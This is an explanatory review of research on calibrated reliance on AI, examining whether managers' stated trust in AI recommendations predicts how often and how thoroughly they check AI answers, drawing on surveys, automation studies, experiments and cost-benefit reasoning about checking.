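# Calibrated reliance on AI recommendations: how managers' checking of AI answers relates to their stated trust

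## What trust, reliance and checking mean

Calibrated reliance on AI means following an AI system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. The idea came from research on autopilots, plant controllers and other automation, and researchers now apply it to chatbots and decision tools. When an AI tool recommends a course of action, managers usually cannot tell at a glance whether the recommendation is sound, so they must decide how much effort to spend checking it. Surveys ask them how far they trust AI answers and how often they check them. It is not obvious how trust and checking should be related, and few studies have looked at managers specifically. Most studies sampled students, knowledge workers or the general public.

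A purchasing manager's AI tool recommends dropping a supplier for late deliveries. She may trust the recommendation but still check the delivery records before she acts, or trust it and send the termination notice that afternoon. She may think the tool is poor but drop the supplier anyway, because the quarter is closing and she has no better information. Or she may distrust the recommendation and ignore it.

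A person can trust a chatbot and still check its answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, about 70% of them students. One respondent reported usually trusting the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checking its response.

People also sometimes use tools they distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and the students saw the correct answer each time. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet they followed it 61% of the time on the fifth question, which was one on which they had felt least sure of themselves. When a later experiment used a question that students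 had answered correctly and confidently, the figure fell to 21%. People seem to rely on a poor adviser mainly when they are unsure of their own answer.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Reliance means acting on an AI answer, regardless of how one feels about it. Stated trust is how far a person says they can depend on an AI system's answers, usually as a rating on a scale. A manager who drops a supplier on an AI tool's recommendation while doubting the tool has low stated trust but still relies on it.

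The standard account of the difference between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of decades of research on people working with machines. *Trust in Automation* defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

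Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since people who trust a system little and themselves a great deal tend to do the work by hand. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. People can also rely on a system they don't trust, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". For example, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily, partly because they faced social barriers in approaching a human expert that they didn't face with a chatbot.

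Some definitions of trust leave no room for checking. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that philosophers often connect trust with not monitoring the trusted party. On that definition, the manager who pulls the records to check a recommendation cannot also trust it, so no survey is needed to establish that trust and checking are opposed. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one is able to monitor that party. Neither their definition nor Lee and See's settles how trust relates to checking, so answering that question takes evidence.

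General trust is stated trust in AI tools overall, while task confidence in AI is a person's rating of how well the AI can do one task. The purchasing manager might rate AI tools highly in general but poorly on supplier contracts. Lee and See describe trust as having high "functional specificity" when it reflects the abilities of a system's separate parts, and low specificity when it applies to the system as a whole. They also cite research on trust between people that found no reliable relationship between global and specific trust. A survey item about "AI" may therefore be a poor predictor of how a manager treats one recommendation.

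### Calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead people to use a system where it will fail. Points below it represent distrust, which can lead people to reject a system that would have helped.

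Their examples show the harm from trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take control as it flew an Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

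Besides being poorly calibrated, trust may also have poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A manager who rates their trust in every AI tool in the company at 3 or 4 out of 5 may be right on average but still not know which tools to doubt.

Calibrated trust concerns attitude and calibrated reliance concerns behaviour, and having one does not guarantee the other. The students who gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 had noticed that it was unreliable, but they still relied on it too much.

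### The four outcomes

An AI answer is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | She follows the answer | She rejects or redoes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

Suppose an AI tool tells a manager that a supplier is failing and advises her to drop it. If the tool is right, she relies well by following the advice and underrelies by dismissing it or redoing the whole analysis from scratch. If the tool has mixed up two suppliers with similar names, dropping the one it named is overreliance, and keeping it is the calibrated choice.

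The table doesn't include trust or checking. A manager who follows every recommendation without checking will do well with a tool that is nearly always right, but her results won't measure her judgement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay participants or crowd workers. They point out that a person who agrees with an AI has not necessarily relied on it, since the person may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the experiments therefore ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, and some score reliance only where the two disagree.

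The grid sorts decisions by how they turned out, whereas *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, sorts them by the evidence available at the time. It defines overreliance as following AI despite signs that it is unreliable or biased, and underreliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. A manager who follows a tool with an excellent record on the one day it fails has overrelied by the grid's standard but not by Irlenbusch's. The grid is easier to score, and the two standards should mostly agree over many decisions, but Irlenbusch's is the fairer test of judgement for a single decision.

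### Grades of checking

Checking means any step a person takes to find out whether an AI answer is right before acting on it. Researchers also use the terms verifying, validating and reviewing. These steps vary widely in which errors they can catch.

The lightest form of checking is reading the answer for plausibility. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults from the general public in May 2025. Some respondents said they look further only when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this will miss errors that are hard to spot. For example, a manager would accept a recommendation about the wrong supplier if its figures looked plausible. Some researchers do not count this step as checking. The questionnaire in *Kolab* (2026), a study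 of people working with AI on long tasks, has one item on verifying information with external sources and a separate one on moving on without further verification if the answer looks reasonable.

Looking up a source means consulting something outside the answer, such as a web search, a company record or the pages the AI links to. A manager who is reassured by a footnote but doesn't open the source has not checked the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they gave weak support.

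Managers can check an AI answer by asking a colleague, who may know more. People also do this online. Among the Reddit posts about legal problems studied in *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), about 30 (19.6%) asked other users to confirm or correct an AI answer. How useful such a check is depends on who replies. A colleague who has dealt with the supplier can catch the confusion of names, but one who only reads the same summary and agrees adds little.

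Asking another AI is quicker. Fifteen of the Reddit posts (9.8%) described putting the same question to several models and comparing the results, and one user described making them "argue with each other". Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because models that learned from similar material can share a mistake. Asking the same model again is weaker still. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) distinguishes "cross-checking" against other sources from "double-checking" with the model that gave the answer, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it is. Among the student comments that mentioned verification, 30% described double-checking.

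Redoing the work is the most thorough check, but it also takes the most effort. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports interviews in which one university student described recalculating figures by hand after finding errors, and another described running the code that the AI had produced. The definitions above handle this kind of check awkwardly. If a manager rebuilds the analysis and finds that the tool was right, the grid classifies this as underreliance, although she could not have known beforehand that the tool was right. Lee and See mention a proposal that operators who monitor a machine imperfectly may be behaving well, because they weigh the effort of watching against the chance of a failure. The same reasoning suggests heavy checks where errors are likely or would do serious harm, and light ones elsewhere.

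Diligent checking can also fail if the person lacks the knowledge to interpret what they find. Another student in the *Impacts* interviews had limited confidence in judging AI output but still consulted authoritative sources. All of these people could truthfully say in a survey that they check AI answers.

### Why the direction of the relation matters

A survey answer is a self-report, a person's own account of what they do or feel. A behavioural record is evidence of what they did, such as clicks, logs, edits or overrides. These records are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that chat logs preserve what users typed next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. They would not include the manager's phone call to the warehouse. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI-mediated financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately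 and, where possible, recording whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

Firms mostly have managers' self-reports of trust to go on. A firm may cite these survey scores as evidence that its managers use AI tools safely, but that follows only if stated trust predicts what managers do. If managers who trust more check less, a rising score may be a warning sign. If managers come to trust a tool by checking it, a rising score may instead reflect careful checking. If trust and checking are unrelated, the score doesn't indicate how much managers check.

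Stated trust predicts some behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher trust scores followed AI advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This moderate correlation leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained, and it does not show whether the advice they followed was right.

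The link between trust and vigilance is less clear. Lee and See report that people may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. But they also describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that measured people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

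There are three views of how checking relates to trust. The first is that people check because they distrust the tool, so those who check more should report less trust. The second is that checking is a routine part of careful work, like proofreading, which people do whatever they think of the tool. The third is that checking builds trust, because people who test a tool and find its answers sound come to rely on it more.

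## The view that people check because they distrust

Checking takes time, and a person who expects an AI answer to be right has little reason to spend it. On this view, the more a manager trusts a recommendation, the less she checks it.

Suppose that dropping a good supplier by mistake would cost the company £10,000, and that pulling the delivery records would take £200 of the purchasing manager's time and would certainly expose the mistake. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 2%, because 2% of £10,000 is £200. A manager who thinks the tool is wrong one time in twenty should therefore check, while a colleague who thinks it is wrong one time in a hundred should not.

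Trust should make no difference when the stakes are high enough or low enough. By the same calculation, both managers should check if the mistake would cost £100,000, because the threshold falls to 0.2%, and neither should check if it would cost £1,000, because the threshold rises to 20%. So even if people do check because they distrust, stakes and time also affect how much they check.

### Operators who watched less

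The evidence for this view predates chatbots. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation. Part II*, ran two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated pasteurising plant. The operators could leave the controls to the automation or work them by hand, and they rated their trust in it. They used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

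Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. If trust in AI works in the same way, a manager who finds a made-up delivery date in a tool's answer may start to doubt all its answers about suppliers but still accept the forecasting tool's output.

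Later researchers found a similar pattern among drivers. Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, gave 35 people in a driving simulator a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust in the automation tended to look up and monitor it less often. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust looked at driving-related areas more often and reported a heavier workload, while drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos.

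*Understanding Is Key* is a field study of railway signallers using automation in their normal work. Signallers with more faith in the automation and a better understanding of it intervened less often, and the researchers concluded that these signallers were more content to leave it unmonitored. But understanding distinguished the frequent interveners from the others better than beliefs about the system's reliability or competence did. A signaller who knows what the system will do next may have less to watch for. The researchers suggest that trust in real-world automation may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation.

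Operators also stop watching automation for reasons other than trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, which means monitoring automation less closely than one should. They found that it occurs when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Most managers work under similar conditions, and a manager with forty emails waiting may skip a check she knows she should make.

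Many researchers now treat monitoring as a measure of trust. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, eye-tracking researchers interpret frequent looks at the automated process as a sign of low trust. A study that measures trust this way can't test how trust and monitoring are related, because it already assumes that people monitor more when they trust less. The useful studies also ask people to rate their trust, as Muir and Moray did.

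Watching a machine also differs from checking an answer. An operator can glance at a gauge that is already in view, while a manager has to decide to open the delivery records, and a wrong recommendation may read just as well as a right one. The operator studies make it plausible that people check because they distrust, but evidence about why people check AI answers has to come from studies of people who use them.

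### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

The most direct evidence of that kind comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and about 72% were under 35. Few can have been managers, because "Management" was one of the occupations they could choose and it wasn't among the five most common, the fifth of which had 23 people.

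Each participant described three times they had used AI for work, where possible one to create something, one to find information and one to get advice. Lee and colleagues removed vague, duplicate and irrelevant examples, which left 936. These included a nurse making a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and a trader looking for new strategies. Participants answered yes or no to whether they had done any "reflective/critical thinking" during each task, and answered yes for 555 examples (59%).

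For each task, participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. At the end, they answered questions about their general trust in generative AI and their tendency to reflect on their work.

Lee and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each rating relates to the odds of a yes when the other ratings stay the same. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. Task confidence in AI had a coefficient of −0.69, so each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds by e^−0.69, or about one half. One extra point would lower odds of 1.5 to 0.75, which is a chance of about 43%, and a second would lower the chance to about 27%.

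| Rating | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task confidence in AI | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect on work | 0.52 | 1.68 | 72% |
| General trust in generative AI | −0.01 | 0.99 | 60% |

The table gives the change per extra scale point for the confidence ratings, and per standard deviation for general trust and the tendency to reflect. All the relationships except the one for general trust were statistically significant after a correction for the large number of predictors. The one for confidence in evaluating the output was only just significant (p = 0.046).

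The result for task confidence in AI is what the view predicts. The results for the other two confidence ratings suggest that people also need to be able to check, which the arithmetic above left out. Workers who could have done the task alone have something to compare the AI's answer with, but those who couldn't may accept it because they have no alternative. Similarly, the undergraduates in the experiment by Jones and colleagues followed an always-wrong assistant mainly when they were unsure of their own answer.

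Participants' written comments fit the same pattern. Lee and colleagues found that 83 of the 319 mentioned trust in AI, or reliance on it, as a barrier to thinking critically. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do so easily, and "just never thought about it". But the researchers also include in this barrier people who doubted themselves, such as one who felt unable to compose legal letters. Some of the 83 may have accepted the AI's work without trusting it much.

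### The reasons people give

Kelley and colleagues asked their sample of US adults an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results. Of 890 usable answers, 669 (75%) described checking at least sometimes, and 216 (24%) described checking rarely or not at all. Habits varied widely among those who checked. Only 117 people (13% of the 890) said they always check, and 226 (25%) described comparing the answer with another source.

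Many respondents said they checked because AI makes mistakes or because they did not trust it. Some had learned this from experience, including one who had received references that did not exist. Other respondents did not check because they trusted AI, in one case because "it has access to the entire internet". Others had checked at first and then stopped as they came to trust the answers. The view predicts that a person will check less as their trust grows, but these accounts also suggest that the early checks helped to build the trust.

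Other reasons had little to do with trust. Some people checked because they were responsible for the results, or because they did not want to send a client something wrong. Others skipped checking because they used AI only for entertainment, because checking would defeat the purpose of a quick tool, or, in one case, "out of laziness". One respondent's employer required staff to check every AI response, so suspicion affected only how thoroughly this person checked. They used a second tool for the responses that seemed suspect.

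The knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues gave similar reasons. Of these, 116 said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. One was a pharmacist who double-checked a professional development record because an error might lead to suspension. Participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically. For 55, the task was too trivial to need it, and 44 mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota. Eleven thought it was not their job, including a marketing worker whose colleagues verified the text. Another 58 had difficulty inspecting the answers, for example because they did not know the subject. People in these last groups might distrust an answer and still not check it.

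Most of these reasons fit the arithmetic at the start of this section, which includes the chance of an error, how much harm it would do, and how much effort a check takes. The reasons should weaken any overall correlation between trust and checking without refuting the view. For example, a manager whose employer requires checks will make them even if she trusts the tool completely.

Kelley and colleagues' survey is also limited evidence for the view. It shows that some people connect distrust with checking, but not that people with low trust check more. People asked to explain themselves tend to give reasons that sound sensible, and distrust is a sensible reason to check. Kelley and colleagues did ask respondents how trustworthy they found AI results, but they analysed those ratings alongside excitement, concern and perceived usefulness, and did not compare them with checking.

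### How far critical thinking stands for checking

Lee and colleagues' result is the better test because it is a correlation between ratings and reported behaviour. But they asked about critical thinking, which covers much more than checking. Participants who answered yes saw a list of six tactics, and only one was explicitly about comparing the output with other sources. Another was considering whether the output was well structured and the right length.

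In their written answers, 114 participants described cross-referencing the output with external sources and 23 described looking at the sources that the AI had cited. But 45 described adjusting the style and 30 described writing or revising their prompts. One participant had to heavily edit ChatGPT's text for a company website because it was boring and full of clichés. Someone could make edits like these and answer yes without checking any facts. The coefficient of −0.69 therefore describes a broad activity that includes checking, and checking alone might fall more or less steeply as confidence rises.

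Before the main questions, Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email or verifying that code was accurate. They wanted people to recognise critical thinking in their own work, but the examples probably also raised the number of yes answers. The question asked whether participants had "ever" done any critical thinking during the task, so a brief moment was enough for a yes. For both reasons, the 59% is a poor estimate of how often workers check AI answers.

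The examples are less of a problem for the coefficient, because the difference between confident and doubtful participants would remain if the examples prompted both groups about equally.

A bigger concern is the order of the questions. Participants said whether they had thought critically about a task, and explained why or why not, before they rated the AI's ability to do it. Someone who had just admitted to not thinking critically might rate the AI highly to justify this. In that case the low scrutiny would explain the high rating, whereas the view assumes that trust explains scrutiny.

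Easy tasks could also produce the correlation. AI tools are good at correcting grammar, and an error in a routine message usually does little harm. A worker could reasonably rate the AI highly for such a task and give the result little thought. The regression controlled for whether a task involved creation, information or advice, but not for its difficulty or importance. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring task difficulty in future work, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation.

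Whether this counts against the view depends on why people check less on easy tasks. The view is right if they check less because easy tasks make them more confident in the AI. But they may check less because little depends on the answer, in which case confidence doesn't explain the difference. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by giving people the same task with the same stakes and changing only what they believe about the AI's accuracy.

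### Why general trust predicted nothing

The −0.01 for general trust is the hardest result to reconcile with this view. If people checked because they distrust, those who distrust AI tools overall would report more critical thinking, but they did not.

Sample size is not a convincing explanation for the lack of a clear relationship between general trust and critical thinking. General trust and the tendency to reflect on work both vary only from person to person, so both estimates rest on 319 people, not on all the examples they described. Yet the tendency to reflect had a clear relationship with critical thinking.

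Lee and colleagues suggest that the task ratings may already have captured what general trust would have explained, because people's confidence in AI varies by task. If that is the whole explanation, general trust should predict critical thinking when considered alone.

Akgun and Toker (2026) provide a rough test in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*. They surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, using almost the same yes-or-no question but about academic work. Before building a larger model, they calculated simple correlations, which don't adjust for other ratings. The correlation between students' ratings of AI's credibility and their critical thinking was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students are not managers, and credibility is not quite the same as general trust, but the result suggests that general trust may have had little effect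 even before accounting for the task ratings.

The students' confidence correlated with critical thinking at 0.080. This was statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and it would be negative if people checked because they distrusted the AI. Akgun and Toker took their confidence questions from Lee and colleagues but asked about working with AI in general, not about a particular task. Students who were confident in themselves also tended to be confident in the AI when asked this way, so the researchers combined the answers into one score. They think people answer a general question based on a single sense of being capable with AI. Among the knowledge workers, self-confidence and confidence in the AI had opposite relationships with critical thinking, so a score that combines them could easily have a correlation near zero.

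The general trust scale in the knowledge-worker survey has a similar weakness. It includes the items "Generally, I trust GenAI", "GenAI helps me solve many problems" and "I rely on GenAI". An experienced user who checks everything could agree with the last two.

General trust did predict how much effort participants reported. In the survey item closest to checking, Lee and colleagues asked whether "evaluating and quality checking" took more or less effort with AI than without it, on a scale from −2 to +2. A one-standard-deviation increase in general trust was associated with a rating 0.24 lower, and a one-point increase in task confidence in AI with a rating 0.23 lower. People with more trust may have checked less, found the same checks easier, or confused an easier task with less thinking. The researchers acknowledge all three possibilities.

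In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, the more trusting people caught more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, which is another reason to doubt that general trust makes people less watchful. A firm trying to find out where its managers may be skipping checks would probably learn more by asking them how well the tool handles supplier contracts than by asking how much they trust AI.

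## The view that checking is a routine unrelated to trust

A manager usually reads a contract before signing it, even if she has worked with the lawyer for ten years. She always reads contracts, her name will be on this one, and a bad clause could be expensive. On this view, people check AI answers for similar reasons, so those who trust AI a lot should check about as often as those who trust it little. That would explain why general trust did not predict critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers.

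### Trust and checking among chatbot users

Pyae tested the relationship between trust and checking directly, with 153 participants from technology-oriented online communities. About two-thirds used a chatbot daily, and nearly half were in computing or IT. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About 67% agreed that they double-check, but only 37% agreed that they trust the answers. Nearly half chose the midpoint for trust.

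The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This is evidence against a moderate or strong tendency for trusting people to check less, but it does not rule out a weak one. With 153 people, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23 and could easily have missed one of 0.1.

Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. When Pyae left them out, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Answering this way pushes the correlation upwards because someone who picks 5 every time, for example, appears to trust the chatbot completely and check everything. The five participants probably weren't reading the questions, so −0.12 is probably the better estimate.

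The new figure is still not statistically significant, and Pyae treats the finding as robust. But the new figure has the sign the distrust view predicts, and five careless respondents were enough to hide it. The survey therefore cannot show that trust and checking are unrelated, especially as noise in single-question measures tends to shrink correlations. It does support the weaker claim that trust explains little of the difference in how often these respondents say they check. Even a correlation of −0.28 would account for only about 8% of the variation.

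Three other habits had small positive correlations with trust:

| Habit | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Often asking the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve an answer | 0.23 |
| Feeling comfortable telling the chatbot when it is wrong | 0.22 |
| Preferring to approve the chatbot's actions before it carries them out | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak evidence that people who trust AI supervise it more closely. They fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, and were no longer statistically significant, when Pyae recalculated them from the rank order of the answers. The five uniform responders will also have raised them. Asking for a shorter answer is not checking, and people who like a chatbot may do more with it.

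Pyae compares checking to proofreading, and suggests that trust changes slowly with experience while people handle each answer out of habit. Asked which kinds of output they always check, 68% of participants chose facts, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. These differences could reflect routine, since people proofread some documents and not others. But participants also complained of invented references and mistakes in mathematics, so they may check facts and numbers because they distrust chatbots on them.

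A larger survey found that people with different levels of confidence in AI describe similar checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Each account described one task and how the researcher had judged the AI's output. Less experienced programmers rated the AI's ability to do the task above their own, and experienced programmers rated their own ability higher, yet the checks they described varied little with experience. Over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person.

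This fits the idea of a routine, but people have to run code to use it, so the most common check took little extra effort. The accounts also show which checks people made, but not how carefully they made them. A doubtful programmer and a trusting one could run the same script while only the doubtful one looks closely at the results.

### When a check is worth its cost

Habit does not explain why people check some answers and skip others. A cost-benefit account does, without assuming that they distrust the answers they check. A check is worth making when

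chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

The supplier example in the previous section assumed that a check would always expose a mistake. Real checks miss some, so the formula includes a catch rate. Suppose that a check costs £60 of a manager's time and catches 70% of errors, and that she has two AI answers in front of her:

| | Contract clause | Meeting summary |
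|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the check catches it | 70% | 70% |
| Loss from the error | £20,000 | £200 |
| Expected saving from checking | £700 | £28 |
| Cost of the check | £60 | £60 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

She thinks the summary is four times as likely as the clause to contain an error, but she should check the clause. Anyone who looked only at her trust in the two answers would expect her to check the summary instead.

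As with the supplier, trust makes little difference when the stakes are this high or this low. The clause is worth checking if she thinks the chance of an error is at least 0.43%, but the summary is worth checking only if she thinks the chance is above 43%. A survey of managers who dealt only with tasks like these would show no correlation between trust and checking.

Trust matters more when the stakes are moderate, so the same formula can fit both the distrust view and the routine view. The views differ on which varies more in practice, people's beliefs about the tool or the losses and costs attached to their work.

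A low catch rate can also keep people from checking. A manager who knows no contract law might catch only one error in a hundred, so reading the clause would save her an expected £10 but take £60 of her time. She may distrust the clause and still sensibly leave it unchecked, though sending it to a lawyer would be better.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller mathematical model on the same principle. A worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. The model also accounts for the time needed to redo the task after the worker finds an error, and for the chance that redoing it goes wrong. If redrafting the clause cost £400 and succeeded 90% of the time, the expected saving from checking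 it would fall from £700 to £616.

The main concern is that a worker and an employer can have different amounts at stake. A bad clause might cost the firm £20,000, while the manager might only be embarrassed and lose part of a bonus, a loss she values at £1,000. The check is worth £35 to her, so she skips it, although it would save the firm £700. She may agree exactly with her employer about how often the tool is wrong, and she is neither careless nor too trusting.

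Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in ability to find errors can make a worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another, for example from checking the AI's work to passing it on unchecked. If managers behave like this, testing for a steady change in checking as trust rises could miss much of the pattern. But because the model assumes a perfectly rational worker, it shows only that people could check selectively without distrusting the answers they check. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

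### Experiments that changed the costs and rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers tried to keep trust neutral by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", never stating its accuracy, and giving no feedback during the main task.

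They then varied how hard it was to check a suggestion. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the AI's proposed path was highlighted, because they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path. In one version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

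Rewards also affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions from the AI. In an experiment with 114 people, each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. The AI was the same throughout, so the difference probably came from how much effort they thought the task deserved.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance, though, not checking itself. Someone who spent two minutes on a large maze and still missed the error counted the same as someone who never looked. The experiments show that effort and rewards affect overreliance. But the researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results, so the experiments cannot show that trust has no effect.

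Other experiments that changed effort and rewards had mixed results. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers whether an AI had correctly copied emissions figures from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This extra work made them correct fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was close to that of the others (68% against 66%). The requirement added more work to disagreeing with the AI than to checking it, so people may have noticed some errors and let them pass.

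A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best.

*Bias in the Loop* also contains evidence against the routine view. Some participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Everyone had the same tables and similar rewards, so differences in stakes cannot easily explain the result. Sceptics also marked more correct figures as wrong, which suggests that they were partly just more inclined to reject figures. But they were more accurate overall, so that inclination is not the whole explanation.

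Payment can also make people avoid AI instead of checking it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more accurate answers. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) examines checking more directly, but with image posts rather than AI answers. Some participants earned $1 for each image they looked up with a reverse image search, and others earned $1 for each post whose credibility they judged correctly. The incentives increased checking and improved participants' judgement.

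Time pressure makes checking harder to justify, because a minute spent on one answer leaves a minute less for the next. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied more on a facial recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 31% under low time pressure and 44% under high time pressure. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment designed to log people's checks while varying time pressure and their ability to check, which would test the cost-benefit account more directly.

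People sometimes fail to check even when it takes only a glance. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes a simulated flight task in which an automated aid told students when to respond to gauges and map positions. The aid was right 94% of the time, though the students thought it was right only about 82% of the time. They also knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. Yet in the six cases where the gauges or map contradicted the aid's instruction, students followed the aid 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

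These students doubted the aid but did not check it, which is a problem for the distrust view. They also hadn't formed a routine of checking. They were steering with a joystick throughout, so even a glance took some attention away from that task, and a mistake only lowered their score in a laboratory. The cost-benefit account would predict little checking under those conditions. Managers have more to lose from a mistake, but many are just as busy.

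### Accountability and company rules

Managers often have to answer to someone else for their decisions, which increases their personal loss from an error, whatever they think of the tool. In the contract example, a manager who values her own loss at £1,000 has no reason to make a £60 check. If she will have to explain a bad clause to the board, she may value that loss at £5,000, and the check is worth £175 to her.

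People in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described this pressure in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026). A sales and marketing lead did further research even when an answer seemed "quite correct", to have references to defend it with. The researchers concluded that people checked "not only" because of general mistrust but also because of outside accountability and the standards of their field. A research and development lead would not let AI make financial decisions, because responsibility for them stayed with a person. These participants held jobs closer to management than most of the people in this section's other studies. However, they were describing their own conduct, and may have overstated how carefully they checked because it reflects well on them.

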